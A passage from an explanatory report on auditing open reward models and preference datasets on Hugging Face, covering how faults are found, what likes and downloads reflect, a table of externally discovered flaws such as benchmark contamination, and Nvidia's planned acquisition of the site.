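|---|---|---|
| 2,000 faulty scores, random reading | 0.8% | about 380 |
| The same, but the reader recognises only half of them | 0.4% | about 770 |
| 50 faulty scores, random reading | 0.02% | about 15,300 |
| 2,000 faulty scores, reading only the top 10,000 | 20% | 14 |

Sorting by score works only if the errors collect at one end. It would not have revealed the TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback, because finding them requires comparing the dataset's prompts with TruthfulQA's. A slight preference for long answers is even harder to detect. Each individual choice can look reasonable, so finding the bias requires statistics on thousands of pairs.

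Many users may never look at the data. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classified 662 discussion threads about 38 popular general models on Hugging Face. Access and licensing came up in 137 threads, and running or deploying the model in 121. Only 12 dealt with benchmark results and 4 with bias or moderation.

Reward models and datasets may attract more technical users, so those proportions may not apply to them. But few models of any kind attract much discussion. Of the 1,280 popular or trending models the researchers first considered, only 60 had at least 50 threads.

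### What likes and downloads reflect

Users see likes and downloads first, and Hugging Face lets them sort search results by either. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined which features of a model's card, files and settings are associated with popularity. Using data from February 2026, they compared the top 10% of 66,909 models with the bottom 80% on 31 such features, ranking the models once by downloads and once by likes.

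The most consistent difference was that popular models had longer documentation. The median model card had 451 words among the most downloaded models and 234 among the least downloaded. It had 483 words among the most liked models and 240 among the least liked. Popular models also had more code examples and more links to papers and to code on GitHub.

A program that used these 31 features could predict popularity fairly well, even though none of them measures quality. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it ranked the popular one higher about 86% of the time for downloads and 85% for likes. The closest to a quality measure is whether the publisher reports test results in the model's metadata, and this differed negligibly between popular and unpopular models.

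Quality may still affect popularity. Skilled teams may both build better models and write longer cards, and the study can't separate the effects of quality and card length. Wu and colleagues stress that their results don't show cause and effect. But neither a long card with working examples nor a high download count proves that a model is accurate. The hobby model that learned to prefer long, polite answers had a clear and honest card. Meta's first Prompt Guard had millions of downloads despite a high false-alarm rate.

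The two signals are also only moderately correlated (rank correlation 0.36). Likes provide almost no information about most models. Before the final selection, the researchers had 967,002 models that were at least six months old and large enough to study, and 93% of them had fewer than two likes.

### Who found the known flaws, and how quickly

The table lists cases in which someone outside the publisher's team found a problem or a strong sign of one. Some release dates are those of the accompanying papers.

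| Component | Released | Problem found | Finder | Method | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, faulty scores | October 2023 | By November 2023 | Argilla | Sorted by score and read the top answers | New pairs from averaged ratings |
| UltraFeedback, TruthfulQA questions | October 2023 | By 2024 | Reported by Nathan Lambert | Compared prompts with the test | Argilla and Ai2 published cleaned copies |
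| Nectar, RewardBench overlap | 2023 | By October 2024 | Liu and colleagues at Skywork | Matched word sequences | None reported |
| Preference 700K, RewardBench overlap | May 2024 | By October 2024 | Liu and colleagues at Skywork | Matched word sequences | None reported |
| ArmoRM, suspected bias toward a small Llama model | June 2024 | By October 2024 | Liu and colleagues at Skywork | Compared scores across models | Skywork adjusted the scores it used |
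| Skywork 80K, RewardBench overlap | September 2024 | By October 2024 | Lambert | Matched word sequences | 4,957 pairs removed, models flagged |
| PIGuard, BIPIA overlap | 2024 | 2026 | Zhuowen Liu | Searched the published training data | Retested on unseen attacks |
| Skywork's 40-million-pair model, suspected overfitting | July 2025 | July 2025 | Wang | Removed a formatting instruction | None reported |

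Specialists made all these discoveries. Argilla made software for checking data, Lambert helped build the leading ranking, and Skywork and Wang built reward models. They usually found the problem while using a component or examining a surprisingly successful one. They would have been much less likely to examine an obscure dataset with the same fault.

The table can't show how many flaws remain undiscovered. If people found half of all flaws within two months and never found the rest, a table like this would still suggest that people usually find flaws within two months. The short delays in several rows are therefore weak evidence that the community catches most problems quickly.

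Two independent audits of the same components could give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one audit found 20 flaws, another found 15, and five appeared in both. The second audit then found a quarter of the flaws that the first had found. If it also found a quarter of all flaws, there would be about 60 in total, and the two audits together would have missed about 30. The estimate would be too low if both audits tended to find the same easy flaws.

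### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Competitors already do much of the checking. Ai2 runs RewardBench and enters its own reward models in it, and Wang, who criticized Skywork, had worked on rival models. Others can still check their findings, because Lambert published the program and Wang described the test in enough detail to repeat. But competition may affect which components they choose to examine.

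Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face would add another conflict of interest. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced an agreed price of $12.93 billion and described Nvidia as the site's largest contributor of open models and data. Its contributions include the HelpSteer datasets and reward models trained on them. After the purchase, Nvidia would also own the site that counts downloads, ranks search results and hosts the discussions where users report faults.

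Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that users won't need Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia could pay for checks that volunteers can't afford, and the announcement lists "model evaluation" among the areas it could help improve. But it does not say who would control these evaluations or how Nvidia's own components would be treated in them.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is not complete. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported the same target on 4 December. RewardBench would remain with Ai2, so reward models would still have a major ranking outside Nvidia's control.
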